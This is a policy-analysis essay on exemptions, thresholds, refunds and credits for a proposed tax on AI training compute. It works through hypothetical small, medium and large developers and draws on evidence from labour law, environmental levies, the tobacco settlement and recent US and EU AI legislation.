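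Shrinking to escape a well-set tax doesn't benefit society, although Kaplow finds that shrinking to escape a rule can. Regulated firms in his basic model still do some harm that they don't pay for, so there is a benefit when they produce less. But M pays for all its harm, so it uses its last five units only if each is worth at least $10m to it after ordinary costs. If M gives them up to become exempt, society loses at least $50m of value to avoid $50m of harm. Society breaks even at best, and the government loses $200m in revenue.

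Kaplow deliberately leaves competition policy and poorly working capital markets out of his model. Those are the main reasons for helping S, so the model can't settle whether to exempt it, though it does show what helping S costs.

### The sixteenth unit

The threshold of 15 units creates a notch. A developer that uses 15 units owes nothing, but one that uses 16 owes $160m. M, which uses 20 units, can save $200m in tax by cutting its use to 15.

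M would almost certainly give up five of its 20 units. It earns $600m from the 20, or $30m each, so it would lose about $150m in sales. Even if it saved nothing on chips, power and staff, it would be $50m better off.

To find how far the notch extends, let v be the value of each unit to a developer after ordinary costs, in millions of dollars. Staying at the threshold is worth 15v, while using x units and paying the tax is worth (v − 10)x. Exceeding the threshold is therefore more profitable only if x is greater than 15v/(v − 10).

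| Value of each unit after ordinary costs | Size a developer must exceed for crossing to pay |
|---|---|
| $15m | 45 units |
| $20m | 30 units |
| $30m | 22.5 units |
| $40m | 20 units |

At $20m a unit, no developer would choose to use between 16 and 29 units. Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson call such a gap the missing middle, after the shortage of medium-sized firms in many developing countries. In their model, the gap can be worth accepting for cheaper tax collection. But it is bad for a policy meant to protect competition, because the missing developers are the ones closest to challenging L. S would also have to triple in size in one step, and investors would have to fund the jump.

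The government could remove the notch by exempting every developer's first 15 units. This is a graduated tax with a rate of zero in the lowest band. M would owe $50m and L $850m, and M would owe $10m more for its next unit. The Treasury would collect $150m less from L without changing L's behaviour, but an allowance does much less damage than a notch.

Regulators often have to accept a cliff at the exemption threshold because a duty, such as publishing a safety plan, is hard to divide. A tax can avoid the cliff because the bill can start at one dollar just above the threshold and rise gradually.

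### Do firms really stay small?

French labour law imposes extra duties on firms that reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that firms clustered just below this threshold. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at about 3.4% of GDP with French wages slow to fall, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

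Those losses are large for what sounds like a modest burden, and the estimates depend on a model of the whole economy. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu later found that some of the bunching came from French firms near the threshold under-reporting how many people they employed. A developer might similarly under-report its chip hours, so officials would need to check the records of exempt developers too, which would reduce the savings on administration.

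Dharmapala and colleagues report similar behaviour elsewhere. When Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989, it favoured firms with sales of up to 500m yen, and firms clustered just under that figure. Italian firms grew more slowly near 15 employees, where firing people becomes more expensive. But British brewers, whose relief stopped growing at 5,000 hectolitres, showed hardly any clustering. One likely reason is that the brewers faced a kink, where only the rate on further output changed, while the French firms faced a notch.

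American livestock farmers have a similar choice. Federal water-pollution rules put heavier duties on large operations, defined as farms with at least 1,000 beef cattle or 2,500 full-grown pigs. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, found that farmers avoided these duties by keeping their herds just below the threshold. The manure from 999 cattle is about as polluting as the manure from 1,000. Firms that bunch below a safety threshold escape the regulator's scrutiny despite being nearly as large as the firms it set out to regulate.

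Medium-sized firms seem to do worst overall. A Cato Institute (2024) research brief found that the burden of complying with American regulation rises with firm size and then falls again. Small firms are exempt from many of the rules, and large ones can hire specialists to deal with them. M would be in the same position under an AI tax with a threshold at 15 units, because it is too big for the exemption but has less revenue than L.

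### Deciding who is small

A government can tax one thing and base exemptions on another. For example, a compute tax could exempt companies based on their revenue, their research spending or what their models can do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that lawmakers should target companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1bn on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. Their proposal concerns safety rules, but a tax raises the same question of whom to cover.

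Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaint about training compute is that it no longer tracks ability well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better the longer it thinks. Training compute doesn't include this extra computing, which happens when someone uses the model. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and maths, and they think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill vetoed that year.

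Training compute is also hard to define. It is unclear whether a developer should count the compute it used to produce artificial training data, whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that officials could settle such questions, but different states might settle them differently, and developers would look for the answers that kept them under the threshold. These problems affect any compute tax, but a dispute over half a unit is worth $5m under a flat rate and could be worth $155m under the notch, if a developer claims 15 units and the inspector counts 15.5.

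Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that basing a risk tax's threshold on dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for those abilities or disclosing them. A developer that found its model could help design a weapon would lose its exemption, while one that never ran the test would keep it. The government could run the tests itself or make the exemption conditional on passing them, but it would still have to know what to test for.

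Spending on research has some advantages over both. It changes more slowly than technology, generalist officials can understand it, and, unlike revenue, it covers a laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that some risks, such as poor protection of secret methods, come from the company and don't depend on the size of any one model.

For a tax, though, a spending threshold can discourage research. A developer just below the threshold might cut research to keep all its compute from becoming taxable, and it could cut safety work first. The definition could exclude safety research, but then developers would relabel ordinary research as safety research. A high threshold also depends on dangerous models being expensive to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1bn threshold suits an industry in which five to ten American firms can build them, but it would be much less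 suitable if cheap copies were available.

Alternatively, officials could grant exemptions case by case. In *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*, Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues modeled pollution rules and found that such discretion can improve welfare, and perhaps even reduce pollution, when the rule is otherwise inflexible. But this requires a regulator who is well informed and wants what is best for the public. With so few companies at the frontier, each application would attract heavy lobbying, and L could afford more of it than S.

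### Old abilities, smaller runs

An exemption based on compute covers more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that pace, an ability that takes a 60-unit run today will take 15 units in 16 months. L would have paid $600m in tax on the 60-unit run, but a developer that reached the same ability 16 months later would pay nothing because its 15-unit run would be exempt.

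The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training grows more efficient. For a risk tax, the lost revenue matters less than exempting a dangerous model.

An early example is V3, a model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the 10^25 threshold that several lawmakers have chosen, yet V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many standard tests.

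Distillation can save even more compute. A developer collects answers from a powerful model, the teacher, and trains a smaller one, the student, to imitate them. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 reasoning model to train several small open models. The 32-billion-parameter version beat o1-mini on a range of tests. The student's developer doesn't have to repeat the expensive training that produced the teacher's abilities, so the compute it uses is a poor guide to what the student can do.

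The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5m of compute. But the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100m on training frontier models. A small company that spent $6m on distillation could therefore produce a model that the bill classed as frontier and still be exempt.

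A tax could count the teacher's compute as well as the student's. If S used five units to distil a model that took L 60 units to train, S would owe tax on 65 units, or $650m. That would close the gap, but it would also end most distillation by small companies, including harmless projects that copy only a narrow skill. It would tax the same 60 units twice, which makes sense only if the student adds as much danger as the teacher did. S also may not know how much compute L used. A simpler rule would deny the exemption to any developer that distils a model above a set size, and tax that developer only on its own compute. S would then owe only $50m on its five units, but the government would at least know that the student existed.

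Officials could instead lower the threshold as methods improve. This keeps it at roughly the same level of ability, but it can make developers liable for the tax even if they haven't changed anything. If the threshold fell from 15 units to 10, a developer using 12 units would go from owing nothing to owing $120m. An allowance for everyone would reduce this jump too, since the developer would owe tax on only 2 units, or $20m.

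### The lines that lawmakers have drawn

Senators Bernie Sanders, Mark Kelly and Ron Wyden and Representatives Greg Casar and Andrea Salinas sponsored the main American tax proposals and had to decide who was too small to pay. California, New York and the European Union have passed AI safety laws with size thresholds.

| Proposal or law | Who falls outside | What applies above the line |
|---|---|---|
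| Sanders bill | Companies with AI receipts of $200m or less | A tax of half the company's equity |
| Casar bill, H.R. 10044 | All but "large AI companies" | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue, at low unemployment |
| Kelly bill | All but the largest technology companies | Taxes on digital advertising, AI usage and excess profits |
| Wyden draft | "Small" data centres, among others | A tax on gross receipts |
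| Salinas bill, H.R. 10102 | Data centres of 1 megawatt or less | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers with revenue of $500m or less, for the heaviest duties | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer, in most cases | Risk assessment and other safety duties |

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, has the steepest cliff. It would require a company whose AI receipts exceed $200m to issue enough new shares to give the government half of its equity. S, whose revenue is exactly $200m, would owe nothing. If S were worth $2bn, one more dollar of sales would cost its shareholders $1bn. The tax would also apply to later share issues, so for every share S sold to raise money, it would have to give the government another. This would be especially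 hard on a young company that depends on investors' money.

The bill's compute threshold applies only to receipts from "AI services", defined as developing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware and advanced robotics count regardless of compute. The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year as training methods improve, to keep it equivalent to 10^25 operations when the law passed. The bill also adds together the receipts of companies under common control. The drafters evidently considered more efficient training and companies splitting up to avoid the tax, which makes the cliff at $200m harder to explain.

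Casar's bill would do much less to keep out entrants, with or without an exemption. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, as long as unemployment is 5% or less. At 3% of revenue, L would owe $600m, M $18m and S $6m. S would owe 3% of its sales instead of 50%, because the tax rises with sales rather than compute.

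The announcement from Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to "large AI companies" but gives no figure for what counts as large. An unofficial summary, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes a tax on large foundation models that exempts some research and nonprofit uses. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the company that deploys the model would pay, and only if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. That rule is reasonable for a tax about jobs, but in a risk tax it would exempt developers of open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they have been downloaded.

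Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes Kelly's targets as the largest technology companies. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act prices computational processing but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Ten kilobytes is a few pages of text. A one-megabyte picture would count as about 100 units, while the answer to a hard biology problem might count as less than one, however long the model had worked on it.

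Wyden and Salinas would tax data centres, so their exemptions cover small buildings rather than small developers. The Tax Foundation notes that Wyden's draft leaves "small" undefined. The draft would also exempt corporate IT departments and data centres built before 2024, except those of the largest companies. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that a tax on receipts falls hardest on the least profitable centres. At a 3% rate, a centre with a 15% profit margin would lose a fifth of its profit, and one with a 5% margin would lose three-fifths.

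Salinas's bill would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That threshold is very low. One megawatt powers only several hundred top AI chips, too few for a serious attempt to build a frontier model. A centre just above the threshold, running at full capacity all year, would use 8.76m kilowatt-hours and owe about $88,000. Start-ups usually rent chips in much bigger centres, whose owners would pass the tax on in the rent. Ramzanali lists operators, owners, investors and cloud providers as the payers of data centre taxes. An exemption for small developers would therefore work only if the developer were the taxpayer, or if there were at least a way to return the money to it.

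The safety laws are further along. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the Washington advocacy group ARI, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500m in the previous year. M, with revenue of $600m, would exceed that threshold, but S would not.

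New York's final law uses the same revenue threshold. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can charge fees to the large developers it supervises. These fees act as a small levy on frontier developers that exempts everyone below the threshold, though they fund supervision rather than put a price on risk.

The EU's AI Act applies its corresponding duties without a revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that has comparable capabilities or reach. This approach fits a risk tax better than a revenue threshold does, but it gives no relief to a company with little revenue and a large model.

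### The cigarette settlement

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits with 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to annual payments that rise and fall with the number of cigarettes they sell. In *The Tobacco Deal* (1998), the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer argued that payments of this kind, though described as damages, were a tax on cigarettes that smokers would pay through higher prices.

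The big companies worried that smaller rivals outside the settlement could undercut them, so the settlement invited other makers to join. A company that signed up within about three months paid nothing on sales up to its 1998 market share, or up to 125% of its 1997 share if that was higher. Above that level, it paid only on the additional cigarettes. Because the exemption was based on past sales, a company founded in 1999 did not qualify. It could join and pay on every cigarette, or stay outside and deposit a similar amount in escrow, which state laws required as a reserve against future lawsuits.

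A flaw in the escrow laws then accidentally created a much bigger exemption, because a company that sold in only a few states could get most of its deposit back. Companies outside the settlement had less than 0.5% of the market in 1997 and roughly 8% by 2003. States then began to change their laws to make the deposits harder to reclaim.

So a large enough exemption can quickly bring in competitors. These competitors mainly sold cheap cigarettes, which is bad for public health. The official exemption protected existing small companies but not new ones. An AI tax that exempted each developer's compute up to its level in, say, 2026 would do the same. It would also give L the largest exemption unless the government excluded L.

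Exemptions can also be very valuable to the companies that get them. During the negotiations before the 1998 tobacco settlement, legislators considered special terms for Liggett, a small cigarette maker that had settled before its rivals. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that those terms were worth perhaps $400m a year to a company whose market value had been about $100m. Liggett's rivals would have raised prices to cover their payments, and Liggett would have sold at those higher prices while paying little or nothing itself.

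## Returning the tax to developers

Low rates and exemptions help a small developer by making its compute cheaper, which also encourages it to use more. A refund can help without encouraging more use. The government charges every developer the full $10m for each unit, then pays back a sum that doesn't depend on how much compute the developer uses. This lowers the developer's total bill, but each extra unit still adds $10m in tax.

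Whether this helps entrants depends on how the government divides the money. Paying every developer the same amount favours small developers. Dividing the money in proportion to sales favours L, and on the example's figures it would turn the tax into a yearly payment from S and M to L.

### A fixed credit

A credit of $80m a year for each developer would give S, M and L the same bills as the graduated schedule ($20m, $120m and $920m) and leave the government with $1.06bn. But S would save $10m for each unit it gave up, instead of $2m.

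The credit works best if it is refundable, meaning that the government pays any credit left after tax in cash. In the earlier example, S would use 10 units if taxed at $2m each but only six at $10m each. With a refundable credit of $80m, S would owe $60m on six units and receive the remaining $20m in cash. Without the cash payment, S would use eight units instead of six, because the credit would cover all the tax on them and it would get nothing for using fewer.

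| Relief for S | Units S uses | S's tax | S's profit after tax | Harm minus S's profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m rate on the first 10 units | 10 | pays $20m | $50m | $30m |
| $80m credit, paid in cash | 6 | receives $20m | $66m | $14m |
| $80m credit, no cash | 8 | nothing | $62m | $18m |

The last column shows society's cost of keeping S in business, before counting any benefit from having another competitor. With 10 units, S earns $70m before tax and does $100m of harm, so the cost is $30m a year. The refundable credit cuts that to $14m because S gives up the four units that are worth less than the harm they do. S is also better off, and the people at risk gain exactly as much as the government loses.

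### Companies that exist to collect the credit

A company that uses one unit of compute owes $10m and receives $80m. Anyone could rent the chips, run anything on them and keep $70m a year, less the rent. If L set up 100 affiliates with one unit each, the group would receive a net $7bn instead of paying $1bn. Under the graduated schedule, splitting up could cut L's bill to no less than $200m.

Refusing to pay cash solves most of this problem. Carlton and Loury's exemption for part of each firm's output has the same advantage, because a firm producing nothing gets nothing. In their model every firm produces more than the exempt amount, so each still pays the full tax on its last unit. Real developers differ in size, and those using fewer than eight units would pay no tax. For S, the cost of this is small, at $18m a year instead of $14m. That seems worth accepting to avoid having to investigate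 every new company that asks for $80m.

The Netherlands spares companies most of its industrial carbon levy in a similar way. According to NL Times' *Industrial CO₂ tax brings in money for Dutch state* (2026), about 250 companies received allowances that covered 39.4m of the 41.1m tonnes they emitted in 2025. They will pay between €37m and €97m, whereas a levy on every tonne at the effective rate of €21.14 would have cost them about €870m. Even so, the government plans to scrap the levy because of worries about Dutch companies' competitiveness.

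If a government wants to pay cash, it needs a test of who is a real developer. A minimum size is simple but creates a notch that rewards extra compute. Suppose the credit starts at five units. A developer using four units would owe $40m, but one using five would receive $30m. Adding the fifth unit would therefore gain the developer $70m, even if that unit produced nothing of value.

The government could instead limit the credit to what the developer spends on staff. An empty company would then have to pay $80m in wages to receive $80m. This makes the scheme unprofitable, provided inspectors check that the staff do some work. But any real developer below the limit could hire at the government's expense. Whatever the test, each corporate group should get only one credit, under rules like those that make connected brewers combine their output.

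Basing the credit on past compute would also keep out shell companies, but it would keep out new developers too. *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* (Sterner and Höglund, 2000) describes a refund that repays polluters according to their emissions in some earlier year. The refund's designer acknowledged that such credits go to existing polluters.

### A refund in proportion to sales

Suppose the government returns all $1.3bn in proportion to revenue. The three developers sell $20.8bn between them, so each gets back 6.25% of its sales. L receives $1.25bn and has paid $1bn, which leaves it $250m ahead. M receives $37.5m and is $162.5m behind. S receives $12.5m and is $87.5m behind, so it would make a loss of $17.5m and stay out of the market.

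L gains because it uses one unit of compute per $200m of sales, compared with a group average of one per $160m. S uses one per $20m. This kind of refund moves money from companies that use a lot of compute relative to their sales to companies that use little, and a developer still training its first product will nearly always be in the first group.

The table compares this with other ways to divide the money.

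| Basis of the refund | S | M | L | Price of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed credit of $80m | pays $20m | pays $120m | pays $920m | $10m for all |
| Equal shares of the revenue | receives $333m | receives $233m | pays $567m | $6.7m for all |
| Shares in proportion to sales | pays $87.5m | pays $162.5m | receives $250m | S $9.9m, M $9.7m, L $0.4m |
| Shares in proportion to compute | nothing | nothing | nothing | zero for all |

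The last column shows that paying refunds out of a common pot weakens the tax. A developer that uses another unit pays $10m into the pot and, with equal shares, gets a third of it back. With shares based on compute, each developer gets back exactly what it paid, so the tax has no effect. A credit of $80m set in advance avoids this because nothing a developer does changes the amount.

### Why L would hardly notice the tax

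Fischer (2003), in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, analysed what happens when large firms share such a pot. If the tax is t and a firm receives a share s of the refund, then the firm's real price for another unit of pollution, with its output unchanged, is

t × (1 − s)

When the tax is refunded in proportion to sales, a firm that receives 2% of the refund effectively pays 98% of the tax. A monopolist gets everything back, so it has no reason to cut its pollution. L has 96% of the sales, so it effectively pays only 4% of the tax on another unit of compute, or about $0.4m. L also uses 100 of the 130 units, so the refund removes almost all of the incentive to cut back from the company that does most of the harm.

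The result is similar if each developer grows by adding compute and sales in its existing proportions. By Fischer's formula, S would pay about 43 cents in tax, after the refund, on every additional dollar it earned. L's refund would slightly exceed its added tax, leaving it with a gain of about a twentieth of a cent per additional dollar.

Raising the rate doesn't fix this when firms differ in size, because no single rate can give them all the right price. In Fischer's model, two identical firms each get half their tax back, so doubling the rate restores the original price. But to bring L's price back up to $10m, the government would have to charge $260m a unit, and S would then face a price of about $257m.

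Fischer's preferred alternative is to fix the rebate per unit of output in advance. If the government announced that it would pay 6.25 cents per dollar of AI sales regardless of tax revenue, L would pay the full $10m for another unit but still finish the year $250m ahead. A fixed rebate would therefore restore the incentive but remain just as unfair to entrants. It might not stay fixed either, since the finance ministry would presumably reset it to match revenue, and L could anticipate this.

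These results come from a Cournot duopoly model, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Both can cut their pollution on the same terms. The bigger firm gets more of its tax back, so it pollutes more per unit of output and pays the smaller firm on net. With L and S, S pays L instead, because S has to train models before it has anything to sell. Unlike the firms in the model, frontier developers set their own prices and sell different products. Fischer expects similar results in such a market, and the 1 − s formula doesn't depend on the duopoly.

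In another version of Fischer's model, firms choose their pollution rates before their output. This order is closer to AI development, where a developer picks a training method long before it sells anything. Two identical firms then act as if they paid nine-sixteenths of the tax instead of half. The results for firms of different sizes are likely to be ambiguous.

Refunds based on sales would also change which companies want a high tax. In *The political economy of refunded emissions payment programs*, Fredriksson and Sterner (2005) point out that firms cleaner than average can receive more than they pay and may therefore lobby for a higher rate. They see this as a way to weaken industry's resistance to environmental taxes. With AI, this lobbying should worry a competition authority, because if the rate doubled to $20m and nobody changed their compute use, L's gain would rise to $500m a year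 and S's loss to $175m.

### When theory favours a refund

Carlton and Loury would add a fixed sum per firm to a tax, either a refund, as in the squared case described earlier, or a charge. If harm rises with the cube of output, the government should exempt two-thirds of each firm's output from the tax. If much of the harm comes from starting up at all, each firm should pay an entry charge. Carlton and Loury give the example of a steel furnace that pollutes when it is lit, however much steel it makes.

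An AI developer could resemble the furnace. Suppose that holding a frontier model causes $30m of expected harm, because someone might steal it, and that each unit of compute adds $10m. S should then pay $130m instead of $20m. In Carlton and Loury's model, the best total payment is always positive as long as harm rises with output, so no firm should get back more than it pays. The model assumes identical, competing firms, which doesn't fit frontier AI, so it is a better guide to what a fixed sum can do than to how large that sum should be.

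Market power is a different argument for refunds, because a refund that rises with sales can offset the lost output that worried Buchanan. Gersbach and Requate (2004), in *Emission taxes and optimal refunding schemes*, found that a tax and a refund can together produce the best possible outcome without outside money if the firms are alike and one more unit of pollution does more harm than one fewer unit of output. Otherwise the firms would need a net subsidy, which their taxes couldn't pay for.

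An earlier working paper, *Emission Taxes and the Design of Refunding Schemes*, has the same result for firms in Cournot competition whose pollution is proportional to their output. If the firms can also cut pollution without producing less, the scheme may reach only a second-best outcome. If no firm can influence the price, refunds based on market share do harm, because there is no shortage of output to correct.

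L certainly has market power, which is a reason to consider this refund. But the refund is designed for several equal rivals, and L has 100 times the sales of S. Compute is also far from proportional to sales, so the refund would mostly pay L to sell more. That might well lower prices for customers, but it wouldn't help anyone challenge L.

Fischer's model holds the number of firms fixed, so it can't show whether a refund would attract entrants. Where firms can enter freely, a refund raises profits and attracts new firms. Some of them mostly take customers from existing firms, and each has its own fixed costs, so the industry can end up with too many firms. A licence fee for each entrant can limit the number. By combining this fee with the tax and refund, a government can in theory reach the best outcome in such a market, again without outside money.

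Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas, in *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, studied the same kind of market without a refund. They found that the best tax on its own could be higher than the harm, whereas the usual advice for firms with market power is to set it lower. A licence fee combined with a tax below the harm could do better than a tax alone.

A licence fee is an unwelcome recommendation for anyone who wants to help S. It follows from the assumption that new firms can enter whenever they expect a profit, so that the likely problem is too many firms. At the AI frontier, too few firms seems the more likely problem, because a single training run can cost more than most companies will ever raise. These models also count only profits, prices and pollution. They leave out the political danger of one company controlling the technology, which is one of the better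 reasons to fund a second or third company.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Since 1992 Sweden has charged the owners of large boilers for their nitrogen oxide emissions and returned nearly all the money to them. These gases damage lungs and acidify lakes. The charge began at 40 kronor a kilogram, or about $5 at the 2000 exchange rate, and rose to 50 kronor in 2008. Each plant's refund depends on how much useful energy it produces.

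At first, the charge applied only to the approximately 200 plants that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year. Sterner and Höglund explain that measuring emissions continuously cost too much for small plants. Taxing only the large ones would have encouraged companies to run small and possibly dirtier boilers instead. With the refund, an average large plant gets back what it pays, so its owner has no reason to shrink it. The government also expected industry to resist a plain tax, which would have put Swedish companies at a disadvantage abroad.

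The government lowered the threshold to 40 gigawatt-hours in 1996 and to 25 in 1997, which brought in about 170 more plants. Fifteen of the plants that joined after the first change produced between 50 and 55 gigawatt-hours, and some of them had perhaps held their output just below 50 until then. Together, these fifteen had only 2.2% of the emissions covered by the charge. French firms bunched much more noticeably just below the 50-employee threshold, but a dirty Swedish plant could avoid only its net payment by staying small, and a clean one would have lost money by doing so.

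Among the original plants, average emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% between 1992 and 1998. Plants that became subject to the charge later started at about the same level as the first group had, and their emissions began to fall as soon as they joined. This is fairly good evidence that the charge caused the drop, since general improvements in boilers should have reached the later plants before then. Sterner and Höglund add that much of the early reduction came from new equipment, but about 4,000 tonnes came from adjusting how the boilers burned their fuel.

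Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), an annual report from Sweden's environmental protection agency, finds that emissions per unit of energy have fallen by about 57% in total, but that the decline has stagnated since the 2010s. In 2024 the agency charged 573m kronor and returned 561m. Of the 415 boilers and other production units, 113 received more than they paid and the other 302 received less.

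Naturvårdsverket's proposal, *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, would cut the refund from 100% to 60% of the revenue and end the exemption for pulp mills' recovery boilers. The smaller refund would make owners pay for part of the pollution they haven't prevented. Under a full refund, the industry as a whole pays nothing for that pollution, and energy stays cheaper than it would be under a tax with no refund.

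Hagem, Hoel and Sterner (2020) found in *Refunding Emission Payments* that a refund based on output needs a higher charge than a plain tax to achieve the same reduction in emissions. Under such a refund, companies rely too much on cleaner technology and too little on producing less. This hardly mattered in Sweden. Sterner and Höglund estimated that a plain tax at the same rate would have reduced energy output by only 2–3%, because the tax would have been less than a tenth of the cost of producing energy. The AI tax, by contrast, is half of S's revenue. If the tax is partly meant to slow the growth of frontier systems, a refund that encourages output works against that aim.

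Sweden's scheme also had many producers. None received more than about 2% of the refund, according to Fischer, so even the largest faced a price of at least 39 of the original 40 kronor. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, likewise note that a refunded charge works like a tax as long as there are many producers. Three AI developers, or even ten, are too few to meet that condition.

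Swedish paper companies, which usually pay more than they receive, once suggested giving each industry its own refund pot. Start-ups could ask for the same. If M and S shared a pot without L, they would pay in $300m on combined sales of $800m, and each would get back 37.5% of its revenue. M would gain $25m and S would lose $25m, leaving S with a profit of $45m. L would pay its full $1bn. But M would get back three-quarters of any tax it paid into the pot, so another unit would cost it only $2.5m, and it would lose a $225m refund if it grew enough to join L. A fixed credit would help both M and S without either problem.

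### What could take the place of energy

Paper mills, power stations and waste incinerators make different things, but they all produce useful heat or electricity that an inspector can measure. Sterner and Höglund call this useful energy a reasonably neutral yardstick and warn that other industries may not have one. A yardstick for AI would have to be comparable between developers and hard to inflate, and it shouldn't reward the danger the tax is meant to reduce.

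Revenue is the easiest measure to audit, but refunds based on it leave S $87.5m behind. Revenue also depends on prices and accounting. A technology company that adds an AI assistant to its office software would have to decide how much of each subscription counts as AI, and a developer that gives its model away would receive no refund. Companies that resell other developers' models would receive far more than they pay. One with $1bn of sales and a single unit of compute would pay $10m and receive about $60m. Sweden faced a similar problem and excludes nuclear power stations from its scheme because they would collect refunds without having any nitrogen oxides to reduce.

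Tokens are closer to a physical output, but they are very easy to produce in bulk. A developer could collect refunds by leaving a small model generating text all night, and a page of filler would count as much as a page of a mathematical proof. Scores on capability tests would be harder to fake, but basing refunds on them would reward developers for building more capable models, which may be more dangerous. Basing refunds on safety results would avoid that, if anyone can measure safety well enough.

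*AI Cap-and-Trade* treats computing operations as the output. It proposes that the government give each large AI company free power allowances based on the number of operations it performs when customers use its models, multiplied by a benchmark for energy per operation. A company that uses less electricity than the benchmark could sell its spare allowances. This makes sense if the aim is to save electricity, but if revenue from a tax on compute were returned on the same basis, each developer would get back the tax it had paid.

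The proposal includes a multiplier that the government could set below one for companies that behave like monopolists. It rejects giving every company the same number of allowances, because a leading company with hundreds of millions of users might have to cut some of them off. That objection is much weaker against an equal credit, because L could serve as many customers as it liked by paying $10m for each additional unit of compute.

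## Spending the revenue on public compute

A government could also spend the revenue on public compute, computing power that it funds for users who couldn't otherwise afford it. Safety researchers and start-ups would apply for chip time much as astronomers apply for telescope time.

Public compute takes longer to help developers than a tax credit, which the tax office can subtract from a developer's bill. Before anyone's costs fall, the treasury has to collect the tax, the legislature has to set the money aside, an agency has to buy machines or rent time on someone else's, and a panel has to choose among the applicants. The plan can fail at any of these steps. Existing programmes run on ordinary budgets and donated chip time, so they provide evidence about every step except collecting the tax.

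### From the tax to the machines

In the United States, tax revenue normally goes into a general fund, and agencies can spend only what Congress votes to give them. An earmark ties a tax to a purpose. Some earmarks still require Congress to release the money every year, while others let an agency spend whatever comes in. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), a bill on the country's main public compute programme, would let the programme spend any fees it collects from users without a further vote. Congress could write a compute tax so that its revenue can be spent in the same way.

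Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The tax and the spending might both pass this way. But senators can strike provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget, so the rules on who gets the chips might need a separate law.

Money that Congress has approved can still be cancelled. For 2025, Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of university research, $234m for major facilities and labelled it emergency funding. President Trump cancelled the money after deciding that it didn't meet an emergency need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The NSF pays for its leading supercomputing facility from the same account (NSF, 2026).

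The agency's whole budget is uncertain too. According to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, the president requested $3.9bn for 2026, Congress provided $8.75bn, and he then requested about $4bn for 2027.

An earmark would protect public compute from some of this, but it can't stop Congress from cutting other spending in return. NSF spends $700m a year on training AI researchers and building AI infrastructure, according to the AAU (2026), which represents leading research universities. If a new tax brought in $1.3bn and Congress then cut that $700m, researchers would gain only $600m. Something like this may already be happening across government, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that federal research funding as a whole is set to fall in 2027.

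### The National AI Research Resource

In 2020 Congress ordered a study of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared service that would give researchers and students computing power, data and training. In *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force asked for $2.6bn over six years. Of this, $2.25bn would pay for computers, data, software and training, in rounds of $750m every two years. Each round of equipment would last six years. Running the service would cost another $55m to $65m a year, and outside evaluation would cost $5m. The plan averages $433m a year, a third of what the tax on L, M and S raises.

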